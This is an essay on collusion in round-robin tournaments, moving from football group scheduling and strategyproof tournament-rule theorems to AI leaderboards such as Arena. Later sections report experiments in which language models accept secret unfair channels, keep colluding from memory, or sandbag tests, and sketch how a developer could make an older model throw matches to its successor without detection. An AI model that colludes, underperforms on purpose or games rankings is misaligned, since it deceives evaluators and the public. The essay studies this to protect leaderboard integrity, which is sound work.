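A team should clearly not throw the match itself, but after a draw it may do better to lose the shootout. Winning the shootout earns only one extra point and leaves the team idle in the last match. If C then beats the shootout winner, a draw in the last match puts both C and the shootout loser through. On these numbers, losing the shootout is the better choice if the team expects C to settle for such a draw more than about 61 per cent of the time.

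Troyano's paper doesn't discuss this possibility. The problem may be minor, because few coaches would give up a point for an advantage that depends on two later matches. Drawing lots for the extra point would remove the temptation, although teams might well dislike that even more.

### Match order in groups of four

In a group of four, a fixed match order can itself give a team a reason to lose. In *Strategic Manipulations in Round-Robin Tournaments*, Sela, Krumer and Megidish (2020) analysed four equal players competing for two equal prizes, with one match played at a time. Suppose player 1 beats player 2 and player 3 beats player 4. The two winners meet next, then the two losers.

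If player 1 also wins the second match, player 4 then beats player 2 and still has a chance of a prize when it faces player 1 in the last round. If player 1 loses the second match, player 4 loses to player 2 and no longer has a chance of a prize, so player 1 can beat it with almost no effort. With each prize worth 1/2, losing the second match is worth 3/8 to player 1, and winning it is worth only 1/3.

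Sela and colleagues recommend a result-dependent order in which the losers of the first round play each other before the winners do. The winners' match then can't affect how hard the losers try. This removes one reason to throw a match, but it doesn't directly apply to the last round of a World Cup group, where both matches are played at the same time.

In *Format and schedule proposals for a FIFA World Cup* (2023), Mario Guajardo and Alex Krumer propose formats for a whole tournament with 12 groups of four. The formats aim to prevent collusion, avoid dead rubbers, give teams equal rest and finish in about a month. In a later version, *Tournament design for a FIFA World Cup with 12 four-team groups*, they point out that the format FIFA approved still allows collusion.

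Changing a fixed match order helps much less when the tie-break rule creates the opportunity to collude, as it did for Denmark and Sweden in 2004. László Csató, in *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion*, simulated the six groups of the 2024 European Championship a million times for each possible set of last-round pairings. Breaking ties by head-to-head results before goal difference raised the probability of a collusion opportunity by 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points, whichever teams met last.

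The pairings mostly affect which kind of opportunity to collude arises. When the strongest team played the weakest in the last round, rather than the second strongest, two teams were 18 to 44 per cent less likely to be able to secure the top two places whatever happened in the other match. But in two of the groups, the same change more than doubled the chance that two teams could secure second and third place if the other match had the result they needed. Csató's main recommendation is to put goal difference first among the tie-breakers, which FIFA did when he wrote but no longer does.

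### Losing to get an easier opponent

Teams may also throw a match to get an easier opponent in the next round, which researchers call tanking. At a 1998 South-East Asian championship, the Indonesian defender Mursyid Effendi deliberately scored an own goal against Thailand. Both teams had already qualified, but the group winner would have to travel to play the hosts, Vietnam. FIFA fined both teams and banned Effendi from international football for life.

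*Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments* (Csató, 2024) measured how often a team would have a reason to tank at the 2022 World Cup. The winner of each group played the runner-up of a paired group, and the two groups finished at different times. If the group that finished earlier had a runner-up stronger than its winner, the leader of the other group would be better off finishing second. Csató counted an opportunity to tank whenever that leader could drop to second by conceding up to five extra goals in its last match.

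The probability was about 25 per cent, and changing the order of the matches and how the groups were paired reduced it by no more than 3 percentage points. Csató calls this effect surprisingly weak, because earlier studies had found that the order matters a good deal for collusion within a group.

Csató suggests that organisers may need stronger measures, such as basing the match order on earlier results, breaking ties at random or letting successful teams choose their next opponents. Basing the order on results seems the least promising of these if it uses only the group's own results, because the leader learns which opponent to avoid from another group's final table. Letting teams choose addresses the motive more directly, since a group winner would no longer have to face a strong runner-up just because of where the two teams finished.

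## Collusion that no match order can prevent

Changing the match order removes some opportunities to collude, but others come from the rule that picks a winner once all the results are in. To study this rule on its own, researchers assume that every entrant has played every other and that no match ended in a draw. The rule picks a winner from the table of results, sometimes partly by lot, so each table determines each entrant's probability of winning.

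Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, want a tournament rule to have two properties. First, it should be Condorcet-consistent, meaning that an entrant that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) is certain to win the tournament. Second, no two entrants should be able to raise their joint chance, which is the chance that one or the other wins the tournament, by having one of them throw the match between them.

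Altman and Kleinberg proved in 2010 that no rule can do both, and Schneider and colleagues worked out how large the pair's gain has to be.

### The one-third bound

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Nobody is unbeaten, so a Condorcet-consistent rule may pick any of them. Call their chances of winning a, b and c, which add up to 1. The joint chances of the three pairs then add up to 2, because each entrant belongs to two pairs:

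(a + b) + (b + c) + (c + a) = 2

The average pair has a joint chance of 2/3, so at least one pair has 2/3 or less. Say it is A and B. If A throws its match to B, B has beaten both opponents and must win. The pair's joint chance rises to 1, a gain of at least 1/3. The other pairs can do the same, since B can throw its match to C, and C can throw its to A.

An equal lottery among A, B and C lets every pair gain exactly 1/3 by colluding, and any other split lets some pair gain more. Adding entrants that lose to all three doesn't lower this bound, so it applies to any tournament with three or more entrants.

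The proof does not depend on when the matches take place. The same table can arise whether A and B meet first or last, and whether the order is fixed or depends on results. If the organisers use the order to separate A, B and C, they only change the values of a, b and c, and the proof holds for all values. The order still matters in practice because it can affect how much A and B know when they play each other.

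The only way to prevent this collusion is to give up Condorcet consistency. Schvartzman (2024), in *Can algorithms make tournament cheating obsolete?*, describes a rule that amounts to picking one match at random and declaring its winner the champion. A and B can't raise their combined chance of the title by fixing their match, because one of them wins it either way. But in a tournament of ten, an unbeaten entrant has won only 9 of the 45 matches and so has a 20 per cent chance of the title. Few sports would accept that, and a leaderboard wouldn't be much use if it usually ranked another model above the one that had beaten all the others.

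### A random knockout bracket

An ordinary knockout tournament with a randomly drawn bracket meets the one-third bound. If the entrants have already played a round robin, the organisers can use the recorded results to decide the matches in the bracket.

With three entrants, one gets a bye, which means it goes straight to the final. In the cycle above, whoever gets the bye wins. If C gets it, A beats B and then loses to C. A and B can prevent this by having A deliberately lose to B, who then beats C. Fixing their match helps them in only one of the three possible draws, because one of them already wins in the other two.

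Schneider and colleagues prove that the gain is never larger than this, however many entrants there are. Suppose Y would beat X but considers throwing the match. This can only help the pair in brackets where they meet and where Y, after beating X, would fail to win the title. Let Z be the last opponent on Y's path to the title who would beat Y. For each such bracket, there are two others in which the fix is useless:

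- Swap X's part of the bracket with Z's. Y now meets Z before it can meet X, and goes out.
- Swap Y's part of the bracket with Z's. X now has to get past Z before it can meet Y. If X manages it, Y can beat X and everyone after that, so the pair wins the title without cheating.

In the second case, a few more swaps ensure that no two brackets where the fix helps lead to the same bracket where it is useless. The fix can therefore help in at most a third of all brackets.

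This result holds only if the colluders don't know the draw. Once they know that C has the bye, A and B gain the whole title by fixing their match. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest releasing the bracket as late as possible, although this inconveniences athletes and spectators.

Ranking by number of wins, as most leagues do, is much worse. Suppose 21 entrants are in a circle, and each beats the next ten and loses to the previous ten, so all have ten wins. However the organisers break the tie, some pair of neighbours has a combined chance of at most 2/21 of taking the title. If the winner of their match loses on purpose instead, the other finishes with eleven wins and takes the title outright. This raises the pair's chance by at least 19/21, or about 90 percentage points. The example is a worst case, since real tables rarely have everyone level, but organisers can't rule out something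 close to it near the top.

### Three or more colluders

A larger coalition can fix more matches. Put five entrants in a circle, each beating the next two. Any entrant can become unbeaten if the two that beat it both agree to lose. There are five such coalitions of three, and each entrant belongs to three of them, so their joint chances add up to 3. At least one coalition has a joint chance of 3/5 or less and can gain at least 2/5. For k colluders, the same argument with 2k − 1 entrants gives

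gain ≥ (k − 1) / (2k − 1)

which is 1/3 for a pair and approaches 1/2 as k grows.

Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule would achieve this bound for every k. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019) disproved this in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* by showing that no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit 939 colluders to a gain of 1/2. They also found a rule that limits coalitions of any size to a gain of 2/3, but under it a single entrant can sometimes improve its chances by losing. They find it hard to imagine 939 teams conspiring in a real tournament, though getting copies of a program to collude would be much easier.

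The best rule so far for three colluders comes from *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024). When a table shows an entrant close to being unbeaten, the rule gives most of the winning chance to the few entrants that could exploit this, so they have less to gain by colluding. It limits three colluders to a gain of 1/2 and still limits pairs to 1/3. An earlier rule allowed three colluders 31/60, so the improvement is small, and nobody knows whether any rule can lower the limit to 2/5.

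### What the colluders have to know

In the proof, A and B know how each of them fares against C. If those matches are still to come, they have to guess, and throwing a match may achieve nothing. Hiding results or playing matches at the same time should therefore help against collusion.

Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, calculated how much. The three-entrant cycle shows where their answer comes from. Suppose A is the favourite against B, B against C and C against A, and each favourite wins with probability p. If the rule settles cycles by an equal lottery, A and B start with a joint chance of 2/3. Now A throws its match to B. With probability p, B also beats C and wins the title. With probability (1 − p)², C beats B but loses to A, and the resulting cycle gives the pair another 2/3 chance. In the remaining cases C wins.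 So

joint chance after the throw = p + (2/3)(1 − p)²

The gain is 1/3 if favourites always win (p = 1), 16 percentage points if they win 80 per cent of the time, and 4 points if they win 60 per cent. If every match is a coin toss, the pair gains nothing. Ding and Weinberg prove that no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a smaller gain for any value of p, and that a random knockout bracket achieves this minimum for any number of entrants.

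Hiding the results therefore works well only when the entrants are evenly matched. If they aren't, anybody who has watched them before can predict the final standings. An AI developer can also run its own models against most of its competitors' in private.

A new calculation shows that match order regains some of its value here. Suppose all matches are even, A sits out the last one, and colluders know only the results so far. If a cycle is settled by an equal lottery, B and C can gain up to 1/6 by fixing the last match. If the organisers instead settle a cycle by tossing a coin between B and C, they have nothing to gain in the last match, because one of them wins the title whenever A hasn't already won it. The largest gain is then 1/8, in the match between A and C, who don't yet know how B and C will do against each other. The improvement is modest, and it disadvantages A, who can never win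 the title in a cycle.

### Two qualifying places instead of one prize

The theorem covers tournaments with a single winner, but two teams would have advanced from each of the three-team groups that FIFA planned. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to prizes for every rank. Its rule picks an entrant at random, ranks everyone who beat it above it and everyone who lost to it below, then repeats this within each of the two sets. If all prizes lie between 0 and 1, no pair can raise its expected combined prize by more than 1/3.

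If prizes fall by equal steps from first place to last, no coalition of any size can gain anything. An entrant's expected rank then depends only on how many matches it won. Each match between two colluders gives the coalition one win, whichever of them wins, so fixing those matches doesn't change the coalition's expected prize money. With three entrants, equal steps make second place worth half as much as first. In Laica and colleagues' model, match order gave nobody an advantage at this same ratio.

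When two equal places are available, second place is worth as much as first. Reversing the one-third proof gives a bound for this case too, though this calculation is new and does not come from Dale and colleagues. Assume that an unbeaten entrant always qualifies and one that loses both matches never does. In a cycle, the three entrants' chances of qualifying add up to 2. Each entrant belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' expected totals add up to 4, and at least one pair has an expected total of 4/3 places or more. If the result of that pair's own match were reversed, one of them would be unbeaten and the other would have lost twice, so they would get exactly one place between them. The entrant that would otherwise be unbeaten can therefore lose to its partner on purpose to create the cycle, which raises the pair's expected total by at least 1/3 of a place.

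If we again leave out Chile, Austria was the unbeaten entrant at Gijón, and its defeat by West Germany produced the cycle. Goal difference then settled the cycle in favour of both teams, so together they gained a whole place. An equal lottery would have reduced the gain to 1/3, and by the bound, no other way of breaking the tie could have been guaranteed to keep it lower.

With the lottery, Austria would also have had to give up a guaranteed place for a two-thirds chance of one. Austria might well have refused to do this for West Germany's sake.

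### Colluders who put themselves first

So far, the colluders have cared only about their joint chance of winning, not which of them wins. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue, 2024) replaces this assumption with a measure of selfishness, λ (lambda). An entrant throws a match only if doing so raises the pair's joint chance by more than λ times the drop in its own chance. At λ = 0, it cares only about the pair. At λ = 1, it counts its own win as worth two of its partner's. If λ is infinite, it never gives up any of its own chance.

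In the cycle with equal chances, A gives up 1/3 by losing to B, and B gains 2/3. The joint gain is 1/3, which equals what A gives up, so A refuses if λ is 1 or more.

Unequal chances can't lower this threshold. When A throws its match to B, A loses its whole chance a, and B gains 1 − b. To deter all three possible throws, a rule needs

1 − b ≤ (λ + 1)a

1 − c ≤ (λ + 1)b

1 − a ≤ (λ + 1)c

Adding these up gives 2 ≤ λ + 1, so λ must be at least 1. No Condorcet-consistent rule can stop less selfish pairs, with λ below 1, from colluding. Pennock and colleagues found rules that stop collusion at λ = 1 in tournaments of up to six entrants, and they conjecture that such rules exist for any number of entrants.

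The standard rules fall far short. Even a random knockout bracket, the format that does best when colluders share everything, leaves selfish entrants room to collude. Suppose one of eight entrants beats everybody except a single opponent, and that opponent loses to everybody else. The weak entrant can't win the title, but it has a one in seven chance of meeting the strong one in the first round. If it throws that match, it guarantees its partner the title and gives up nothing, so even a very selfish entrant might agree to do it.

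Newer rules give an entrant in the weak one's position something to lose by colluding. *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, 2025) presents a rule that rewards entrants for how many opponents they beat and how strong those opponents are. This deters pairs with λ = 11 or more in a tournament of any size. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) lowers this threshold to λ = 2 by adding a bonus for beating an entrant that has lost only one match. An entrant then refuses to collude if it values its own win at least three times as much as its partner's. It is not yet known whether λ = 1 is enough in large tournaments.

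Schvartzman suggests that selfishness may be why collusion is rare in top-level sport. That's plausible, but there is so little proof either way that we don't know how rare collusion is. He also allows that worst-case tables may be a poor guide to real tournaments.

### Two models from one developer

Selfishness does little to prevent collusion when the same company backs both entrants. Ding and Weinberg give the example of a sponsor with two teams in an eSports tournament who wants either of them to win the prize money. An AI developer with two models in a ranking is in much the same position. If it cares only that one of its models comes first, no matter which, λ is 0 and the one-third bound applies in full. With three models, as OpenAI and Anthropic each had in Game Arena, the bound rises to 2/5.

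Collusion can be more attractive to a developer that values one model's win more than the other's. Suppose it values a win for its new model at 1 and a win for its older model at 1/2. The two models are in a three-way cycle where each model has a 1/3 chance of winning, and the older model has beaten the new one. Reversing that result raises the new model's chance from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the older model's from 1/3 to 0. The developer's net gain is 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2, compared with 1/3 if it valued both wins equally at 1.

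The company has these preferences, but the models play the matches. As in Game Arena, the developer would probably have to build the behaviour in beforehand, and the older model would have to recognise its opponent. It wouldn't need to see the standings if the developer had already worked out from private tests that losing would probably help. Successors are usually stronger anyway, so an older model that always loses to its successor would look suspicious only if it did noticeably better against similar opponents.

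Organisers could choose not to count matches between two models from the same developer, so that fixing them would achieve nothing. The models could still throw matches against other companies' entrants, but that seems much less useful to them. Excluding matches would leave gaps in the table, though, and all the theorems above assume a complete one. Ding and colleagues list tournaments in which some pairs never meet as an open problem, starting with how to define an unbeaten entrant.

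## Whether match order affects a ranking of AI systems

Football's three-team problem arises because the teams in the last match meet four conditions:

1. They know the standings.
2. They gain from finishing in a particular place, usually one of the top two.
3. They can choose the result, or at least steer it.
4. They play late enough for their knowledge to help them.

The same argument applies to AI systems only if all four conditions hold for the models or for somebody acting on their behalf. But match order can affect a ranking even when every entrant does its best, because some methods of combining results depend on the order of the matches.

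### The same results in a different order

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three start with an Elo rating of 1,000, and K is 32.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A beats B | 1,016.0 | 984.0 | 1,000 |
| B beats C | 1,016.0 | 1,000.7 | 983.3 |
| C beats A | 998.5 | 1,000.7 | 1,000.8 |

A finishes last. It earned 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent, then lost 17.5 to a lower-rated one. If B plays C first, then C plays A and A plays B, each match has the same winner but B finishes last on 998.5. A hand calculation shows that the winner of the last match comes first in all six possible orders. The Bradley-Terry model gives a three-way tie for every order, since each entrant has one win and one loss.

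Such cycles occur when language models act as judges. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three models compare pairs of homeless households and pairs of emergency patients, and measured how often the choices formed a cycle. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three. They also cite earlier work that found more cycles among items of similar quality, whose ranking is easiest to change.

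A two-point gap means little, because the higher-rated model should still win only 50.3 per cent of the time. Longer runs of wins or losses have a larger effect. Suppose a newcomer plays 20 matches against established models whose ratings stay at 1,000, and wins ten of them. With K at 32, it finishes on about 1,048 if it loses the first ten and wins the last ten, and on about 952 if the wins come first. The Elo formula would give a model with the higher rating a 64 per cent chance of beating one with the lower rating, even though their records are identical. With K at 4, the value used in *MTalk-Bench*, the gap shrinks from 97 points to about two.

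Chatbot Arena originally used Elo updating. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, explains in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) why it stopped. The ratings varied so much that LMSYS had been recalculating them over 1,000 random orders of the votes. Elo updating also gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players, whose strength changes. Most language models stay the same after release, and LMSYS had the full record of votes, so it switched to a Bradley-Terry fit. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has published the code for this fit and uses it for all its leaderboards. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that scores updated match by match never converge to a model's true strength, whereas scores from a fit to all the results do.

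*am-ELO* (2025) and *PsychePass* (2026) also replace match-by-match updates with a single fit because of the order effect. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps Elo updating but repeats it over several shuffled orders. Repeating the updates also works in the cycle above, where each entrant's rating averages 1,000 over all six orders.

A Bradley-Terry fit ignores match order because it assumes that each model's strength stays constant, but the date of a match can still matter. When LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. The June version may have been worse, but LMSYS also considered two other explanations: the site's users might have changed over the summer, and the March version had never faced the models that arrived after its retirement.

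A Bradley-Terry fit does not prevent collusion either. When every pair has played equally often, it ranks entrants in the same order as their win totals, with a draw counted as half a win. Ranking by wins is far more open to collusion than a random knockout bracket, as the circle of 21 entrants showed. The three-team problem also remains. If A has drawn with B and lost to C, a draw between B and C still puts both ahead of A, as in football. The fit gives the same ranking no matter when B and C play, but they can only know that they need the draw if they play last.

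In a knockout contest, the early rounds decide who is left for the later ones. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested 52 models in six elimination games based on the television series *Squid Game*. The first game tested whether models could follow instructions despite interruptions, and 35 per cent of them survived. When this game came fifth, 77 per cent of the remaining models survived it in one sequence and 31 per cent in another. In a third sequence, no model got past the fifth game. These reruns were small, so chance may explain some of the differences.

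### What the entrants can see

A model that answers a single isolated prompt, as on Arena, has no information about the standings or which other model is answering. Contests with several rounds can give a model more of this information.

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote programs that competed in games such as poker and simulated tank combat. Each tournament in the main ranking had two models and 15 rounds. Before every round, the models could edit their programs and read the logs of their earlier rounds. Their only other memory of those rounds was any notes they had left in the code.

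Each model was instructed that its performance over all the rounds would count. The published text includes neither a league table nor the number of rounds, and the two sides appear in the sample logs only as "p1" and "p2". From this, a model could work out its score against its current opponent, but not how either of them was doing against the other six, so it couldn't tell which result would hurt a third model.

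Yang and colleagues also ran 20 tournaments in which six models competed at once. This format is closer to a football group, since two entrants could in principle work together against a third after seeing the earlier results. The researchers suggest using such tournaments to study coalitions.

Models don't always use the information available to them. In more than 65 per cent of its rounds, each model except the two Claude Sonnet models made changes that nothing in the logs or its own tests could justify. In a separate trial where three models could read their opponent's code, GPT-5 did so in only 13 per cent of rounds but still won more often than the other two. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make better use of the logs.

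Chen and colleagues describe adding live tournament information to the models' prompts. Their published templates don't include the wording, so it is unclear whether the prompts contain anything like a full tournament table. The templates do show what information the models get in two of the games. In one, models cross a bridge where every step has a safe panel and a trap. Each model's prompt shows where earlier models fell, so the first model has to guess, while later ones can often copy a safe route. Going late therefore helps a model survive even without collusion.

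The other game, marbles, is more like the Gijón match. Two models start with ten chips each. In each of up to 20 rounds, one sets a question and the other gains a chip for a right answer or loses one for a wrong answer. The prompts include both scores and the name of the opposing model. On average, 9.7 models entered this game and fewer than one was eliminated, so in most matches both players apparently survived. The elimination rule isn't entirely clear, because exactly half the models were eliminated when this game came first.

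Two models could help each other through by asking easy questions if they take turns as questioner and both can survive. The remaining entrants would then face one more rival in the next game. But the questioner's instructions in the template are to take all 20 points, with no mention that both players might go through. Most models also struggled to find questions that strong opponents couldn't answer, so an honest match would look much like a collusive one.

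Memory could also allow models to return favours. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) paired copies of the same model and rewarded them for colluding. For each of three current models, the researchers collected 15 pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, then tested whether the collusion continued after they removed the reward, replaced a partner or wiped both agents' memories. Tournament organisers can easily wipe models' memories between matches.

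### Who gains from a particular place

A model's aim of winning may come only from its instructions, as with Game Arena's poker prompt. The marbles template describes a "high-stakes, zero-sum game".

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested how much such instructions matter. They had twelve models play two four-player games, one about bluffing and one about sharing an orchard. They offered a player either a private channel to one other player or secret hints for the two of them, and said that this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the models accepted both offers at least 98 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted the same tools when the offer didn't mention unfairness.

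The researchers then removed the instruction to maximise points and survival. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still always accepted the private channel. The seven open-weight models that had always accepted continued to do so. Some models will evidently take an unfair advantage without being explicitly told to win, though they could still see the rules and the scoring system.

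This seems to be the nearest experiment to match-order collusion, but it doesn't vary the order of matches. Seating order matters within the bluffing game because only the next player can challenge a bluff, so an ally is most useful in the next seat. The offers didn't reveal the seating order, so the models couldn't use it to choose partners. Many alliances also failed because the chosen partner refused. GPT-4.1 picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 97 per cent of the hint offers it accepted, and Claude turned down every invitation.

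Developers care about rank. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The press follows the rankings from week to week. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the week of 16 to 22 November, reports that a new Google model took third place with 1,513 points and pushed one of Meta's down to fourth with 1,511. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh and pushed Claude Opus 4.6 down to eighth, with only two points separating seventh place from tenth.

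For two rival companies to collude, though, some result has to suit both. They can't both have first place, so neither has much reason to lose to the other for the sake of publicity. A threshold that several entrants can cross is more like football's two qualifying places:

- In elimination rounds, several models can go through together, so two of them could benefit at the expense of a third. Developers gain from this only if they care how far their models get.
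- Votes on the unreleased versions that a developer tests on Arena may influence which one it releases. But these versions all belong to the same company, which mainly wants to find the best one.
- The press can create a threshold by drawing a line at a round number. 凤凰网 notes that no Chinese model had reached the overall top 20. The highest, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488 points, two behind the models in joint 18th place.

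People who bet on the leaderboard can profit from a company finishing in almost any place. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a contract on which company would have the third-highest Arena score at noon Eastern Time on 31 January 2026. Its 221 traders had exchanged $129,000. Somebody who bet on a company in second place would have wanted it to drop to third. If companies had tied for third, the place would have gone to the one whose name came first alphabetically.

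According to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*, the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket run monthly markets on who leads Arena. A Polymarket contract on Anthropic pays out if any eligible Anthropic model comes first, while a Kalshi contract names a single model. DeFi Rate points out that somebody with a Kalshi contract on Claude Opus 5.5 would lose if another Claude model overtook it.

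### Whether a model can lose on purpose

AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". They mostly study it because a model might hide a dangerous ability from safety testers, but throwing a match would take much the same skill.

The strongest models can deliberately underperform on selected tasks, at least on some tests. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which leading models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their general performance. In other experiments, some models underperformed strategically without being told to. This selectivity matters most for collusion, because a model that throws one match still has to do well in the others.

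Smaller models are clumsier at deliberately underperforming. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models instructed to underperform on multiple-choice questions favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. This lowers the score but leaves a recognisable pattern.

A bad result alone doesn't prove that a model underperformed on purpose. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests whether models will underperform when they have a reason to, and counts an answer as sandbagging only if it is wrong and another model concludes from the reasoning that the mistake was deliberate. Tournament organisers could apply a similar test if they could see the models' reasoning, which developers don't always disclose.

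A multiple-choice score far below chance can be evidence of deliberate failure, because the test-taker must know the right answers to avoid them. Clinical psychologists have long used this to detect faked memory problems. The method doesn't work for matches, because a weak player can honestly lose every game. Organisers would have to compare the result with how the model does against similar opponents.

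That comparison needs a lot of games. If two equally strong models play 40 games without draws, a given model will win 13 or fewer about 2 per cent of the time. A league of eight equal models has 28 pairs, and either model in a pair could be the unlucky one, so the organisers should expect about one result this lopsided even if nobody cheats.

A model has less control over the result than a football team does. It can usually lose by playing badly, but it can't guarantee a win, and a draw normally requires both sides to cooperate. A deliberate loss is enough for the Gijón pattern, in which one side lets the other win. This wouldn't work well on Arena, because a model that can't identify its opponent would have to give bad answers in every match, which would mainly lower its own score.

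### Whether any match has to come last

In a group of three football teams, one is idle during each match because footballers can't play two matches at once. Copies of the same model can play simultaneously, so an organiser could start A against B, A against C and B against C together, before any result was available. Yang and colleagues already ran their tournaments in parallel, mainly because the models took so long to respond.

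The rounds within each tournament still took place in sequence, and the last one could count for more than the others. If two models had won the same number of rounds, the one with the most recent win won the tournament. This rule gives both models a reason to try harder at the end, if they know when the end is coming, but no reason to collude.

Arena has no last match, but betting markets check its leaderboard at set times to settle bets. They will next do so on 31 December 2026, Kalshi at 10 a.m. Eastern Time and Polymarket at noon. DeFi Rate notes that a change of leader between the two checks would affect only Polymarket's result. Anyone who could organise enough votes would therefore know when to use them. New models would be the easiest to move up or down the ranking, because they have far fewer votes than established ones.

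Developers can manage without a late match, because they have their private tests and can decide when to enter a new model. How far the four conditions hold depends on whose behaviour is in question:

| | Sports team | Model | Developer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the standings | Yes, from the public table | Not from an isolated prompt; partly if it receives scores or logs | Yes, from public leaderboards, with private tests to fill the gaps | A human voter can look them up; a model usually knows only what its prompt contains |
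| Gains from a particular place | Qualification, prize money or an easier next opponent | Only if training or instructions give it such an aim | Publicity and sales, perhaps whichever of its models does well | Usually nothing, unless it is also an entrant or has money on the result |
| Can choose the result | Can lose alone; needs its opponent's help for most other results | Can lose on purpose, but seldom against a chosen opponent if names are hidden | Only indirectly, by training a model to lose or choosing which models to enter | Yes in a single match, but less so when many judges vote |
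| Acts late enough to use what it knows | Yes, in the last match | Rarely, and never if all matches run at once | Has less need to, because private tests predict many results | Yes, if voting stays open and the scores are public |

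## How AI leaderboards have been shown to be open to fixing

Researchers have found several ways to fix a pairwise ranking of programs or AI models, and none of them relies on match order. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) lists the known ways of distorting a leaderboard, including rigged votes, private testing, selective publication of results and decisions about which models to include, but match order is not among them. Football teams need to know the standings before they can collude, whereas these methods mostly depend on recognising particular entrants or adding new ones.

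### Programs that recognised each other

The clearest example of entrants colluding in a round robin dates from 2004. The contest used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players choose many times, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. Each time, both players get three points if they both cooperate and one if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets none.

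The 2004 contest marked twenty years since Robert Axelrod published the results of his two famous tournaments for programs that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Its organisers made some moves go wrong at random and invited researchers to enter more than one program each. A group at the University of Southampton entered 112, in four teams of 28.

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain how their teams worked in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Each program began every match with a fixed sequence of moves, from which its teammates could recognise it as an ordinary member or the team's leader. When an ordinary member met its leader, the member kept cooperating while the leader defected, scoring five points a round to the member's none. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against everyone else, which held down rival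 programs' scores. One of the leaders won the tournament with 13 per cent more points than its closest competitor.

Over 200 rounds without errors, a leader could collect almost 1,000 points from one of its own helpers, while two strangers who always cooperated would get 600 each. Against outsiders, the leader played tit-for-tat, an ordinary strategy that copies the opponent's last move. In the researchers' own test tournament, where one move in ten went wrong, tit-for-tat came sixth out of 18 without any help. When they added a leader and four helpers to the same field, a member of that team won 96 per cent of the time.

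Southampton had decided beforehand which of these programs should win, so the others only had to recognise it, and none of them needed access to the standings. Each pair met once, and the programs responded only to the moves in the current match, so the scheme would have worked equally well in any match order.

The organisers of the 2005 contest limited each institution to 20 programs. Many more researchers entered teams that year, and in the tournament without errors, programs from different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton again won the tournament with errors, by 5 per cent.

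Other researchers proposed playing a series of round robins and removing the lowest scorer after each, expecting this to soon eliminate programs that sacrifice points. This helped in tournaments without errors, but Rogers and colleagues found that it could backfire when programs sometimes made moves by mistake. Their helpers gained more from cooperating with each other than they lost to the leader, and usually finished just below it. When the program with the lowest total score over all the rounds was removed, a team of three or more won every time.

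Such a scheme can be hard to detect. Slany and Kienreich, who entered a rival group of colluding programs, showed that a group could disguise its members as independent strategies. They also proved that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program is colluding, though organisers can still look for suspicious results.

### Voters who can tell the models apart

On Arena, recognising a model's answers is mainly useful to voters, because the answers are anonymous and anyone who wants to favour a model must first work out which one it wrote. In Huang, Nasr and colleagues' *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), simple classifiers identified a model's answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy for most of the models tested, using little more than the words in each answer.

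The researchers then simulated rigged votes on Chatbot Arena's past data. About 1,300 rigged votes were enough to push the leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o with 14,500 votes, down to fourth place. Pushing an older version of GPT-4o, which had 77,500 votes, from third to fourth took about 3,100.

An attacker who votes only when the chosen model appears has to send many more requests than the number of votes they cast. Lifting Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took about 700 votes but 45,000 requests. Limits on how often people can vote are therefore a useful defence. Chatbot Arena already had such limits, along with protection against bots, and was adding logins as a result of the research. Its operators knew of no real attempt to rig the leaderboard at the time, though a careful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

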